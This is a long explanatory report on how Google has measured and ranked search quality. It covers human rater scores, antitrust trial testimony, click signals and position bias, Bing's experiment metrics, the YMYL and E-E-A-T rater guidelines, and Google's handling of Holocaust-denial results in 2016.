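Technical queries are a more serious problem for accuracy. A rater who has never written a program can see that a page discusses the right error message, but can't easily tell whether the suggested fix works. According to a Google presentation that Dintzer read out, users may have "hours to years of experience" with a topic that raters have only a few minutes to grasp. He gave the example of someone who wants to hang a 500-pound picture and has done it before.

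Nayak answered that raters are supposed to put themselves in the place of a typical user. Most people have never hung anything that heavy, so they may want steps that an expert would find too basic. This is a convincing defense of how raters judge relevance, but not of how they judge accuracy. A beginner can't tell whether the recommended hooks will hold 500 pounds, and neither can a rater who thinks like a beginner, so someone who knows about hooks has to check.

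Ratings also provide little information about rare kinds of question. A Google presentation reproduced in *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* said that a million IS ratings were plenty for adjusting ranking curves but gave only a "low-resolution picture" of how people use search results. For example, Google was ranking pages with "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in the title too low for queries that began with "dr". The set of 15,000 rated queries held only a couple of relevant examples, whereas Google's records of clicks held about a million. A sample of 15,000 queries may likewise include no questions about a particular obscure drug.

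The set-up of a test can also change its outcome. Google shows raters all results as they would appear on a phone. In one comparison with Bing, about a third of the queries had come from desktop computers. As Oard understood it, Bing had built richer pages for desktop users, which raters couldn't fully see in the phone format. When raters compared the engines on desktop screens in 2020, an internal document described Google as "comparable to Bing". In another 2020 comparison, Google copied Bing's results without giving Bing the user's location, and Google looked much better. When both engines had the location, Bing showed a map and listings, while Google showed only links.

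### How rater scores get into the ranking

Google has said publicly, including in *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search*, that ratings don't directly affect how a page appears in its results. In September 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT, two models that help Google find and rank pages, rely on two main sources of data: 70 days of search logs, or a share of them that the published ruling redacts, and scores from human raters.

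The finding fits the testimony that Google's witness, Nayak, had given in court two years earlier. He agreed that Google sometimes uses documents with IS scores to train its ranking models. Google trains RankBrain, which can adjust the scores of the top 20 or 30 pages, on queries and clicks, then fine-tunes it (trains it further) on the smaller set of rater data. It does the same with RankEmbedBERT. Rater data also helps to set many of the simpler signals, as Hyung-Jin Kim's account of fitted curves showed.

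Google's public statement can still be true in the same sense that Cutts's remarks about Panda could be. A bad score doesn't by itself lower the ranking of the page that received it. As in the 2008 patent, each score is only one training example, here among perhaps a million, and the system can rank a page without looking up that page's score.

In the simplest possible model, an average, one rating matters little. With n ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, changing one of them from 0 to 100 moves the average by 100/n, which is 0.0001 points for a million ratings. But if all raters give pages with a professional medical layout five points too many, the average for those pages will be five points too high, however many raters there are. Real ranking models are more complicated, and a neural network can partly memorize single examples, so one rating may matter somewhat more than this. Even so,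 raters as a group have a good deal of power over all pages, though a single rater has almost none over a particular page.

This influence has also become harder to trace. Nayak testified that in Google's early years, engineers built the ranking functions by hand so that they could understand what had gone wrong when a search failed. In 2015, Google began using deep learning for ranking, which trains neural networks with many layers. A 2019 presentation described deep learning as "still a black box" and gave this as a reason not to turn ranking over to it entirely. Nayak agreed that doing so would be risky. A preference for medical-looking layouts may go unnoticed inside a neural network, whereas an engineer who finds one in a hand-built curve can correct it.

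Outsiders can't easily look for it either. The 2025 ruling requires Google to share the click and query data behind RankEmbed with qualified competitors, but the plaintiffs conceded that Google could keep the raters' scores.

### Teaching to the test

Google may overstate the quality of its ranking if it uses raters' scores both to train the ranking and to measure it. This became an issue at the trial because of an experiment by Edward Fox, Google's expert witness, to test how much Google's quality depended on its huge supply of user data. Google froze a copy of its search engine and retrained six ranking components with much less of that data, to imitate the amount that Bing had. The IS4@5 score fell by only 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117, so the true effect could have been zero. Google's own measurements put it 3.924 points ahead of Bing, nearly eight times the value that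 Nayak gave to Wikipedia. On those figures, the missing user data explained about 3% of the lead.

Oard objected that the lead itself was probably too large, partly because Google had been "teaching to the test". According to his slides, Google chose settings for Navboost that would maximize the IS ratings of the resulting lists, fine-tuned two models, RankBrain and DeepRank, on IS data, and used rating data in training the other three of the six components. Bing couldn't train on the IS score because the score's details are secret.

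Oard compared the two companies to driving schools, one in the United States and one in Britain. Each school's students will do better on their own country's driving test, although both groups may drive equally well. He didn't accuse Google of cheating, but he thought that any company that trains on its own measure will tend to have "a somewhat inflated opinion of itself", and that Bing would too if it did the measuring.

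The argument is easy to put in symbols. Let an engine's IS score be Q + B, where Q is its true quality and B is whatever else raters reward, such as a professional layout. The measured gap between Google and Bing is then

(Q_Google − Q_Bing) + (B_Google − B_Bing)

Training on IS data raises Google's Q but also tends to raise its B. Bing trains on a different measure with different quirks, so there is no particular reason to expect its B to rise. The second bracket will therefore tend to be positive, and the gap will look bigger than it is.

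New test queries would expose a system that had memorized the right results for the old ones, but not one that had learned the raters' tastes, because raters with the same habits and the same manual would score the new results too.

Judge Amit Mehta asked how one could correct for the effect. Oard said he could only suggest bearing in mind that the gap might be somewhat overstated, and he didn't estimate by how much. He added that an outsider could ask Google and Bing each to measure both engines. If Google also won clearly on Bing's measure, its lead could hardly be a product of its own training. Nobody had run that experiment for the trial.

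Nayak had given Google's best answer a month before Oard testified. For years, he said, people at Google had believed "almost as an article of faith" that a higher IS score meant a more helpful search engine. They eventually tested this by making changes that moved the score and watching whether people searched more or less. Usage followed the score roughly linearly over the range they tried, although users couldn't have known anything had changed. The published transcript omits the size of the effect, and the researchers warned that the relationship might not stay linear for much larger changes.

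Oard also agreed, under cross-examination by Google's lawyer, that experiments with raters are valuable and complement tests on live users, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) for the afternoon of November 15. He added that he had no preconceived view of whether a live test would show a larger or smaller gap between Google and Bing. This testimony helps Google a little, but it doesn't address the objection about training on the measure.

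The usage experiments are better evidence against this objection, because ordinary users would have had no reason to search more if higher IS scores came only from pleasing raters. Training on the score has therefore probably made Google more useful overall, even if its lead over Bing is smaller than Google measured. The experiments are much weaker evidence about accuracy. A user who finds the wrong dose of paracetamol but thinks it is right will be satisfied with the search and will probably use Google again.

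## Why clicks were not allowed to define a good result, 2005–2017

Every click on a result gives the search engine free evidence of what the user wanted, which raters often have to guess. Google was collecting about a billion new examples of user behavior a day by the time of *Unified Click Prediction* (Lehman, 2023), a set of internal slides that became public in the antitrust case. The slides have no date, but an e-mail in the same exhibit is from June 2016.

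They compare about a million rater scores with about 100 billion clicks, or 100,000 clicks for every score. The "dvm" example, in which Google ranked vets' pages too low, drew on about as many clicks as Google had human ratings in total. Very small effects can be detected with this much data. If a tenth of users click on a page, an estimate of that rate from 100 users is typically off by 3 percentage points, while an estimate from a million users is typically off by only 0.03 points.

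Google nevertheless relied mainly on raters to judge its results. The Noisy Channel's *How Google Measures Search Quality* (2008) reports that Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, had described this choice. Google did use clicks in the ranking itself, where it had to work out how far to trust them.

### How Navboost uses clicks

Navboost, the signal built from 13 months of clicks, dates from about 2005 and may be older. It is a lookup table, according to notes published by the US Department of Justice of Nayak's 2025 call with an expert witness. The table shows how often users clicked on each page for a given query, and which queries led to clicks on a given page. It holds counts and no analysis of what a page means, and Google's engineers call it a "memorization" system.

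Navboost keeps separate counts for different places, and for phones and desktop computers. A 2014 Google newsletter, which Dintzer read out in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, shows why. Desktop users who searched for "Norton Pub" meant a publishing company, while phone users wanted a pub. Two of the three results that phone users clicked most were about a pub in Rochester, New York, which didn't help phone users in other states.

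Google uses Navboost, along with many other signals, to cut tens of thousands of retrieved pages to several hundred. Navboost can't help a page until Google has shown it and someone has clicked on it. Extra data also brings less and less benefit. Nayak testified that Google found no meaningful change in search quality when it shortened Navboost's memory from 18 months to 13 in 2017 (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)*, 2023).

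### People click on what comes first

A click partly reflects where the search engine put the link. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that recorded the eye movements of Cornell University students while they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. In the first round, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often.

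That could simply mean Google's first result was usually better. In a second round, which produced usable recordings of 16 students, the researchers secretly reordered the results for some of them. Six students saw Google's normal results, five saw the top two swapped, and five saw the whole page reversed. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges compared the titles and excerpts for relevance.

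With the results in their normal order, when the first was more relevant than the second, students who clicked on only one of the two chose the first in 19 of 20 cases. When the second was more relevant, they still chose the first in 5 of 7 cases with the normal order and in 10 of 17 with the top two swapped. In total, they picked the worse result in 15 of these 24 cases. These numbers are small, and several of the clicks came from the same students, but the contrast with 19 of 20 is large.

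Clicks also depend on the quality of the other results. Students who saw the results in reverse order clicked on less relevant ones, on average, than other students did. A mediocre page can therefore get clicks because the pages around it are worse.

Google had the same trouble with an early signal that compared how often users clicked on a link with how often Google had shown it. Nayak gave the example of the query "currency conversion" in a call whose notes the US Department of Justice published. The first link might be reasonable but no better than the second. It got more clicks because of its position, so the signal kept it in first place, where it got still more. A Google engineer then developed a version of the signal that took position into account.

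Redactions hide the formula, but a simple correction would divide a page's click rate by the rate that an average page gets in the same position. Suppose an average page gets clicks from 40% of users when it ranks first and 15% when it ranks second. Page A ranks first and gets 38%, and page B ranks second and gets 18%. A has more than twice as many clicks, but it scores 38/40 = 0.95 while B scores 18/15 = 1.2, so B should move up.

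Joachims and colleagues tested another solution, which treats clicks as comparisons. If a user passes over the second result and clicks the third, the system records that the user preferred the third. It counts only clicks that go against the order on the page, so a result gains nothing from being first. In the first round, these comparisons matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% agreement among the judges themselves. Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) later found that the approach also works across several searches in which a user rewords the same query.

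A search engine can therefore learn a good deal about relevance from clicks if it interprets them carefully. But the judges assessed only how promising a result looked, so the 80.8% doesn't show how often people click on accurate pages.

### What a ranking by clicks would promote

Even if Google could remove every effect of position on clicks, they would still only reflect what people want to click on. According to Lehman's slides, ranking by that alone would promote low-quality clickbait, pornography and appealing pages that had little to do with the query, and would demote official pages. It would also make Google too forgiving of "optionalization", which probably means treating some query words as optional. A note with the slides compares relying on clicks to cheating: "Memorizing instead of understanding the material."

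A user decides whether to click after seeing little more than a title and an excerpt. Someone who wants to know the daily limit for paracetamol might well choose a headline about a deadly painkiller mistake over the NHS's plain "Paracetamol for adults".

Nayak told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that page quality was "a little anticorrelated with clicks". When Google made small improvements in page quality, its results in experiments on live users tended to get worse. If it moved clickbait down the page, for example, some users still went looking for it, which counted as a loss in the experiment. Nayak believed that better pages were beneficial in the long term, but a team that approved only changes with good click figures would have rejected some of these improvements.

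A search engine can catch some clickbait by measuring how long users stay on a page before they return to the results. According to Kim, Google has also done this. The method works when a page disappoints users right away. But a long visit, like a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, shows only that the user seemed satisfied.

Clicks also favor old pages, which have had more time to collect them. If the recommended dose of a drug changes, a page with the new dose starts with no clicks, while Navboost may still count a year of clicks on a page with the old dose. Nayak said that Google has to compensate for this. Rare queries get few clicks, so a handful of careless ones can noticeably affect the results. Clicks are also easy to manipulate, which was one of Nayak's reasons for not ranking pages simply by predicted clicks.

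In his slides, Lehman still proposed using clicks, and described what users want to click on as a "proxy objective" close to the real goal. He planned to predict which results users would click on if they had a fair chance to see them, boost those results, and then fix the problems with quality and relevance. Google had already worked this way for years, but several teams were predicting clicks by different methods, and Lehman proposed to unify them.

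The plan was attractive partly because it had a clear test. Engineers can train a system on past clicks and check how well it predicts new ones, whereas judging overall search quality means balancing several measures and some things that nobody can measure. According to the slides, this balancing would mostly move to a later stage, so the plan depends heavily on the patches. If they miss a popular medical myth, a system that predicts clicks accurately will promote it.

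### The Bing bug

An experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, showed how badly measures of use can mislead. Bing tests changes by randomly assigning users to groups that see different versions. In this experiment, a bug gave some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that those users made over 10% more distinct queries each and brought in over 30% more revenue each. Microsoft's executives wanted more of both, so the bug looked like a success by the company's own goals.

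People who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked better next to bad results. Taken literally, the figures were a reason to make Bing worse on purpose. Kohavi and colleagues compared this to a shop that raises its prices and makes more money until its customers go elsewhere.

The team couldn't ignore the number of queries, because Microsoft wanted a larger share of all searches. Instead, it split the number into three parts:

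queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Users per month can't serve as a measure in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session are hard to interpret, since a fall could mean people found their answers sooner or gave up. The team wanted this number to fall, but only if users still completed their tasks. It chose sessions per user as the key measure to increase, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

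Suppose people average 10 sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries. A bug raises queries per session to 2.4 and cuts sessions to 9.2, for a total of about 22 queries. Queries rise by 10%, and only the 8% fall in sessions shows that people are starting to leave.

Revenue remained a goal, provided it didn't grow at the expense of measures like sessions per user. Greg Linden (2012) recalled that without such a condition, pop-up advertisements won tests at Amazon because they raised revenue in the very short term. They stayed on the site for months, until the company could show that they were hurting customers' happiness and long-term revenue.

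Sessions per user would have exposed the Bing bug if the affected users had started visiting less often. The metric is less useful for small changes, because people take time to change their habits. Like Google's usage experiments, it also can't detect a wrong answer that users believe.

### Signals that engineers can repair

Google compromised by using clicks as one kind of evidence and checking the whole system with raters' IS scores. Kim told the expert witness that clicks, the words on a page and the links to it are the three basic signals of whether the page fits a query, according to call notes that the US Department of Justice also published. Page quality is separate and largely unrelated to clicks, according to Nayak. Google also uses clicks in live experiments, in which it can mix results from the old and new rankings into one list and see which ones people choose. But Nayak said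 that clickbait misled such experiments too easily for them to be Google's main measure.

Google also built most of its signals so that engineers could inspect and correct them. Kim said that engineers look at the data for a signal and choose a curve, such as a sigmoid, which is shaped like an S:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the raw measurement, m is the midpoint at which the score reaches one half, and k controls how steep the curve is. In extreme cases, engineers pick the midpoint by hand instead of fitting the curve to data.

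Suppose x is the share of visitors who stay on a page, with m = 0.5 and k = 10. Increasing x from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the page's score from 0.12 to 0.50, while increasing it from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score only from 0.88 to 0.98. A site that already does well therefore gains little by faking more long visits. If a bad page still ranks too high, an engineer can see which signal lifted it and adjust that curve.

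Kim said Google built signals by hand so that it would know what to fix if anything broke. He thought this gave Google a big advantage over Microsoft, whose complex machine-learned systems he considered hard to repair. Kim spent years developing Navboost, so he isn't a neutral judge, and he gave no figures on how fast either company fixed its errors.

Nayak made the same argument about Google's early years, when, he said, things "reliably" went wrong. In 2007, for example, a search for "French Revolution" returned too many pages about that year's French presidential election, in which candidates had talked about revolutions in policy. Google's engineers adjusted the ranking to correct this, according to a newspaper article quoted in Linden's *The perils of tweaking Google by hand* (2007). The company also tested such changes, because a change that fixes the results for one query can easily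 worsen them for others.

### The case for machine learning

This caution may have made Google's results worse. By 2008, its best machine-learned ranking model matched and sometimes beat the hand-tuned formula on Google's own quality measures, according to Norvig's account in Linden's *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008). Google still used the formula. Norvig suggested this was partly hubris, because the experts who had written the formula believed they could do better than a machine. The search team also worried that a learned model might make catastrophic errors on queries very different from its training data.

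The charge of hubris is plausible. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas teams tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, so experts' confidence in their own ideas is weak evidence that the ideas work. The worry about catastrophic errors was also reasonable, because a model can match the formula on average and still give a few people terrible results.

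The case for machine learning became much stronger in 2015, when Google launched RankBrain. Nayak called it the biggest improvement in search quality he could remember, and said a later model, DeepRank, brought the biggest since then. He gave the example of the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Google had been showing a page about filling prescriptions in general. With DeepRank, it found a US health department page on whether a friend or relative can collect a patient's prescription. Long, unusual queries like this one have few clicks, so a system that interprets the wording has a clear advantage over one that relies on past clicks.

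These gains show that hand-built signals had been missing things people needed, including answers to health questions. But DeepRank relies on methods that researchers didn't publish until a decade after 2008, so its gains don't show that Google should have switched then.

The strongest argument for end-to-end learning, in which one model does the whole ranking, is that it could find useful patterns that no engineer would think to write down. Nayak objected in 2023 that such a system would be "very hard to control". Google got some of the benefit of learning while keeping some control. It could break DeepRank's output down into parts that resembled its traditional signals, and results improved when it combined DeepRank with those signals.

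By January 2025, Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with a larger role for language models. That larger role makes errors harder to fix, because a language model that writes answers has no single accuracy curve for an engineer to adjust. Developers often have to train the model further to correct an error, then test whether they have introduced new ones.

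## Written standards for high-stakes topics, 2013–2025

Google doesn't require its raters to know any medicine. According to Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the September 2025 edition of its manual for raters, they need experience as ordinary web users, a thorough knowledge of the manual, and practice. Few of them will know from memory whether a drug dose is right, so Google starts with how much harm a wrong page could do, which an ordinary person can judge fairly well. The greater the possible harm, the more evidence of trustworthiness the rater has to look for.

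### Which topics count as high-stakes

Google calls high-stakes topics "Your Money or Your Life", or YMYL. Under the 2025 edition of its rater guidelines, a topic is YMYL if content about it could significantly affect people's health, financial stability or safety, or the welfare of society. A topic can qualify because it is dangerous in itself, such as violent extremism, or because inaccurate content about it could cause harm, such as the symptoms of a heart attack or what to do in an earthquake. The harm may fall on the reader, other people affected by the reader's actions, or society.

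Raters consider four kinds of harm. "Health or Safety" includes physical, mental, and emotional harm. "Financial Security" is about people's ability to support themselves and their families. "Government, Civics & Society" covers elections and voting, trust in public institutions, and other public matters that affect people's lives. "Other" covers anything else that could hurt people or society.

Google treats YMYL as a spectrum and gives raters examples at three steps along it:

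| | Clearly YMYL | May be YMYL | Unlikely to be YMYL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Evacuation routes for a tsunami | Weather forecast | Music award winners |
| Advice | When to go to the emergency room | How often to replace a toothbrush | How often to wash jeans |
| Shopping and reviews | Buying prescription drugs | Review of a type of car | Buying pencils |

A small error in an evacuation route can kill people, whereas one in a weather forecast rarely hurts anyone. Google says most topics are not YMYL ("Your Money or Your Life"). Somebody could hide a computer virus in a page about rainbows, but that wouldn't make rainbows a YMYL topic.

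In doubtful cases, raters treat a topic as likely YMYL if a careful person would look for experts or highly trusted sources to prevent harm, or if even minor inaccuracies could cause harm. The topic probably isn't YMYL if most people would be content to ask their friends about it casually.

These tests require common sense but no medical knowledge, so thousands of raters can apply them in much the same way. Their weakness is that they depend on how dangerous a topic seems. Paracetamol is so familiar that many people might casually ask a friend how many tablets to take. The question about minor inaccuracies should catch this case, but only if the rater knows that a few extra tablets can be harmful.

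### How the definition changed

The YMYL category dates from at least 2013, although Google (2019) wrote in a white paper on disinformation that it had introduced the category in 2014. Search Engine Land's *In Quality Raters’ Handbook, Google Adds Higher Standards* describes a leaked copy of version 4.2 of the guidelines, dated June 7, 2013, which Google confirmed was genuine. That version had a section on YMYL that was missing from both a version leaked in September 2012 and a shortened version that Google released in 2013. Google may have been thinking of version 5.0, from March 2014, which was "rewritten from the ground up", according to Jennifer Slegg's account in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Quality Rating Guidelines* (2014).

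The 2013 version applied the label to pages that could affect a person's "current or future well being". Its examples included pages that ask for bank details, sell things, or give medical, legal or financial advice. Google told raters to hold such pages to especially high standards and to be less forgiving of amateurish design on medical, legal and financial sites. Any rater can judge a site's design, but design is weak evidence of whether a drug dose on the site is correct, because someone with no medical knowledge can hire a good designer.

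Version 5.0 added E-A-T (expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness). Like the 2013 version, it called for medical advice to come from people or organizations with suitable expertise, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google Search Quality Guidelines Now Reward Expertise, Authority, Trust*. Google also gave raters warning signs, such as contributors who choose their own topics without oversight, or who earn a fee per article and bonuses for traffic. These signs fit the content farms that Panda had targeted three years earlier fairly well. In 2016 Google added an instruction to rate informational pages lower if they contained demonstrably inaccurate content or debunked conspiracy theories.

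Google's *General Guidelines* (2019) still defined YMYL by the type of page. The list covered shopping and financial transactions; financial, medical and legal information; news and official information "important for having an informed citizenry"; and a category for everything else. Taken literally, it classed an online shop that sold only pencils as YMYL, along with a page about chemotherapy.

In July 2022 Google dropped its list of topics and told raters to think about harm instead. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality rater guidelines update* (2022) attributes the four kinds of harm, the spectrum and the table of examples to this revision. In a summary quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022), Google said YMYL would now focus on topics that need a high level of accuracy "to prevent significant harm". This was an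 improvement because raters have limited time, and a label that covers too much of the web doesn't help them decide where to spend it.

In the 2025 edition, Google renamed the third kind of harm and added election and voting information to it, along with other information about government and civics that affects people's lives. The category had been called "YMYL Society" and covered groups of people, issues of public interest and trust in public institutions, according to Briefly's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Updated 9/11*. Google also added examples for rating AI Overviews in this edition.

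Google described the whole revision as a "minor update" to Search Engine Land, which reported it in *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. That is probably accurate for elections, because a table in the 2025 edition still lists "How to vote" under the old name, "YMYL Society", which suggests that raters were already supposed to treat voting information as high-stakes. But a rater who has to infer this from "issues of public interest" may miss it, and the new wording makes that less likely.

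### What raters look for

Google added "experience" in December 2022, making the acronym E-E-A-T. Experience means first-hand knowledge, such as having used the product under review. Expertise is the knowledge or skill the topic requires. Google contrasts a skilled electrician with a lover of antique homes who knows nothing about wiring. Authoritativeness means being known as a go-to source, as a government's passport page is for passport renewals.

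Trust is how accurate, honest, safe and reliable a page is. It is the most important of the four, and the other three are evidence for it. Google gives the example of a scam page, which is untrustworthy even if its creator is an experienced and expert scammer.

Raters look at what a site says about itself, what independent sources say about it, and what they can see on the page. For YMYL topics, they should rely on the opinions of experts in the field to judge a site's reputation.

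Google doesn't require experts for everything. In 2014 its example was a forum where people told each other how long their relatives had lived with liver cancer, which it counted as "everyday expertise". The 2025 edition also uses a liver cancer forum as an example, but the members describe how they cope with treatment, and Google leaves life expectancies under different treatments to experts. The newer division is better because a few families' stories can't show how long patients usually live.

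### The two scales and the lowest rating

Raters use the Page Quality scale to judge how well a page achieves its purpose, regardless of the query. It runs from Lowest through Low, Medium and High to Highest, with half-steps in between. The Needs Met scale, whose definitions Google (2023) simplified, measures how helpful a result is for a particular query. It runs from Fails to Meet through Slightly, Moderately and Highly Meets to Fully Meets, which is only for queries that seek one specific result, such as a company's website. The NHS page on paracetamol has the same Page Quality whatever people search for, but it fails to meet the needs of someone who wants tsunami evacuation routes.

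A page must get the Lowest Page Quality rating if it has a harmful purpose, deceives people about its purpose or its owner, or exists to make money with little or no attempt to help anyone. The same applies if its main content is harmful to individuals, promotes hatred of certain groups, or misleads people in a harmful way.

Google's definition of harmfully misleading content includes claims easily refuted by widely accepted facts, such as a false election date; claims that contradict well-established expert consensus, such as that lemons cure cancer; and theories without any reasonable evidence, such as that world leaders are lizard people. Google tells raters to apply this definition to every source, including government and university websites. It tells them to ignore trivial errors, such as a wrong height for a celebrity, and claims about questions with no settled answer, such as which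 healthcare system works best.

A rater can also give a YMYL page the Lowest rating without finding a specific error, if the page is highly inexpert or gives no information at all about who is responsible for it.

### Rating an invented page

Suppose a rater gets a page called "Paracetamol: how much is safe?" from the website of Millbrook Pharmacy, a fictional business. The page is tidily laid out and shows a photograph and the qualifications of the pharmacist who wrote it. The site gives an address and a phone number. The page tells adults to take two 500mg tablets every four hours, up to twelve in 24 hours.

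The rater first considers the page's purpose, which is to inform people. The pharmacy may also hope to win customers, but it isn't hiding that. The topic is clearly YMYL, since a careful person would check a dose with a trusted source.

The rater next considers the potential for harm. Google tells raters to research important claims, so the rater looks up the limit and finds that the NHS allows eight tablets, or 4 grams. The Millbrook page gives the limit as 6 grams. This contradicts expert consensus and could seriously injure someone, so the page gets the Lowest rating despite the pharmacist's qualifications.

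If the page had given the correct limit of eight, the rater would then have judged how well it informs people by assessing its effort, originality, skill and accuracy, and by searching for independent information about the pharmacy and the author. A small local business may have little reputation online, and Google doesn't count that against it. A High rating would be reasonable. If the page gave the right limit but was slightly misleading about cold remedies that also contain paracetamol, the rating might fall to Low, because since 2022 Google has treated mildly inaccurate or misleading information on a YMYL topic as a sign that a page lacks E-A-T.

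A rater who didn't look up the limit would probably also give High to the page that recommends twelve tablets, because it is otherwise the same. Google asks raters to research claims only "to the extent the task time allows". Two more minutes spent on the page can therefore change its rating from one of the best to the worst.

### From the standard to the ranking

The guidelines define what Google is trying to achieve, but they are instructions for people, and Google's ranking software doesn't follow them line by line. In May 2026 John Mueller of Google wrote that "they're not a guide for search ranking", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). In 2017 Google ran more than 200,000 experiments and made about 2,400 changes to its search engine, and it tested each change against the guidelines. A new sentence in the guidelines can therefore influence thousands of decisions,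 in addition to its effect on the ranking models that Google trains on raters' scores.

According to Google's white paper, its ranking algorithms also give more weight to signals of authoritativeness, expertise and trustworthiness when they detect that a query is about a YMYL topic. During a crisis, they give more weight to authority than to freshness or an exact match with the query, because speculation can spread before reporters have established the facts.

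Here is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. Let a page's score be

score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × authority

where w is the weight on authority. Someone asks how many 500mg paracetamol tablets are safe in a day. Page A is a blog post on exactly this question, with a relevance of 0.9 and an authority of 0.3. Page B is a national health service's general page on the drug, with a relevance of 0.7 and an authority of 0.9.

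| Weight on authority | Page A (blog) | Page B (health service) | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (ordinary query) | 0.78 | 0.74 | A |
| 0.5 (YMYL query) | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |

The order flips at a weight of 0.25, where both pages score 0.75. If the software doesn't classify the question as YMYL, the blog still ranks first.

The formula has no term for whether a page gives the right number of tablets. If the blogger is a retired pharmacist who gives the correct limit, and the health service's page is out of date, the extra weight moves the health service's wrong answer to the top.

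### Authority in place of accuracy

Google acknowledged in a 2019 white paper that its ranking system doesn't establish whether a page is factually accurate or what its author intended. The system looks instead for signs of expertise, authority and trustworthiness. Raters' standards include accuracy, but the ranking software has to estimate it from those signs. Google's later remarks about detecting reliable information and factual consensus suggest that it has moved somewhat towards checking content, though it still relies heavily on authority.

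Google gave several reasons for the choice. It can't objectively assess the truth of content at the scale of the web. Much content can't be verified because it lacks context or rests on contested data. Disinformation is often about politics, where free debate matters most and a mistaken judgment by a search company would do the most damage.

These reasons are sound for politics and breaking news. If one company ranked pages by its own view of a disputed policy, it would have enormous influence over public opinion, and users would have trouble noticing its mistakes. The reasons are much weaker for the paracetamol limit, which is public and the kind of fact Google already expects its raters to look up. Google could have had experts check the top results for a few thousand common medical questions without judging political claims.

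How well authority works as a proxy for accuracy depends on how much more often authoritative pages are right. In medicine the difference is probably large, because a health service has staff who check its pages and a reputation to lose, and somebody selling a miracle cure has neither. But across the web as a whole, Google's own researchers found almost no relationship between PageRank and factual accuracy, four years before the company's white paper called PageRank the best known of its authority signals. Authority may work considerably better on health queries than that study suggests, but when Google described the extra weight given to authority, it gave no figures for the effect on accuracy.

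In 2013, readers of Search Engine Land argued in the comments below its article on the leaked guidelines about whether people without medical training could judge medical websites. Russell Hayes mocked the idea. Durant Imboden replied that nobody needs to be a doctor to tell the Mayo Clinic from "Herb's Herbal Viagra Shop", and that raters didn't have to decide which of two specialists had written the more accurate article on pancreatitis. Another reader objected that a good enough imitation of the Mayo Clinic's website would pass.

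Imboden was right that much of the worst medical content is easy to recognize, and a method that removes it does a lot of good. The objection about imitations has become more serious because the standard is public. Google (2015) explained that it had published guidelines in 2013 partly to help website owners understand what it looks for. In October 2026, it added to its public advice an explanation of how raters judge a page's main content (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*). Honest owners deserve to know the rules, but dishonest owners can also learn from them that a named author with medical credentials helps, and inventing a doctor costs far less than hiring one. Google now tells raters to give the Lowest rating to pages with false credentials or made-up author profiles, but raters can only do so when they notice the deception.

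Relying on expert consensus also has a drawback when the experts are wrong or change their minds. A page that reports a new finding early may look like misinformation until the official advice changes. This drawback is usually worth accepting, because for every amateur who is ahead of the experts, many others are probably mistaken.

Developers of AI assistants could use Google's two test questions almost unchanged to decide which answers need the most checking. Authority is harder to apply to assistants. It can help choose the pages an assistant reads, but a sentence the assistant writes has no author with a reputation, and the same model can produce a correct drug dose and a wrong one in the same confident style.

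Even in search, putting more weight on authority helps only if an authoritative page about the subject exists. Google acknowledged in 2019 that people who spread disinformation choose to publish on subjects that have no such page.

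## False and harmful top results, 2015–2022

In December 2016, Google's first result for "did the Holocaust happen" was "Top 10 reasons why the Holocaust didn't happen", a neo-Nazi page on the American white supremacist website Stormfront. Carole Cadwalladr reported this in the Guardian, and other outlets, including Fortune (2016), soon covered it too.

A search for "holocaust" alone brought up no denial near the top. People typed it about 15,000 times a day and the question about 300 times, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's top results for 'Did the Holocaust happen' now expunged of denial*. Google didn't publicly explain why Stormfront came first, but the wording of the question probably helped. Stormfront's page matched it closely and had little competition, because museums and historians write about how the Holocaust happened, and few people except deniers had written a page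 about whether it did.

Google at first declined to act. A spokesperson said it removed content only in limited cases, such as illegal material and malware, The Forward reported in *Holocaust Denial Article No Longer in Google's Top Search Results*. On December 20 the company announced a change to its ranking. It preferred changes that would work for many queries over demoting single websites, according to *Google Demotes Holocaust Denial and Hate Sites in Update to Algorithm* (Roberts, 2016). Google said the change targeted "non-authoritative" information (*Google eyes fix after snafu on Holocaust denial*, 2016), which isn't quite the same as false information.

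The change worked unevenly. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum took first place, but Stormfront sometimes returned to the top over the next few days. Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Roundtable saw no evidence of any change and suspected a publicity exercise. Danny Sullivan, then still a journalist, thought the fix was real but weak and rushed. It was hard to tell who was right because news articles about the scandal were also competing for places in the results. At times only Sullivan's article kept Stormfront out of first place. Later that week Stormfront fell to the second page, and by December 27 it was back on the first, below the museum. Sullivan didn't object, because he thought people who want to fight denial need to know what deniers claim.

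A month later, The Forward's *On Holocaust Remembrance Day, Google Search Still Helps Deniers* reported that typing "Is the Holo…" instead of "Did the Holo…" still produced six results in the top ten that denied the Holocaust. Whatever Google had changed in December didn't yet cover this slight rewording.

### What Google told its raters

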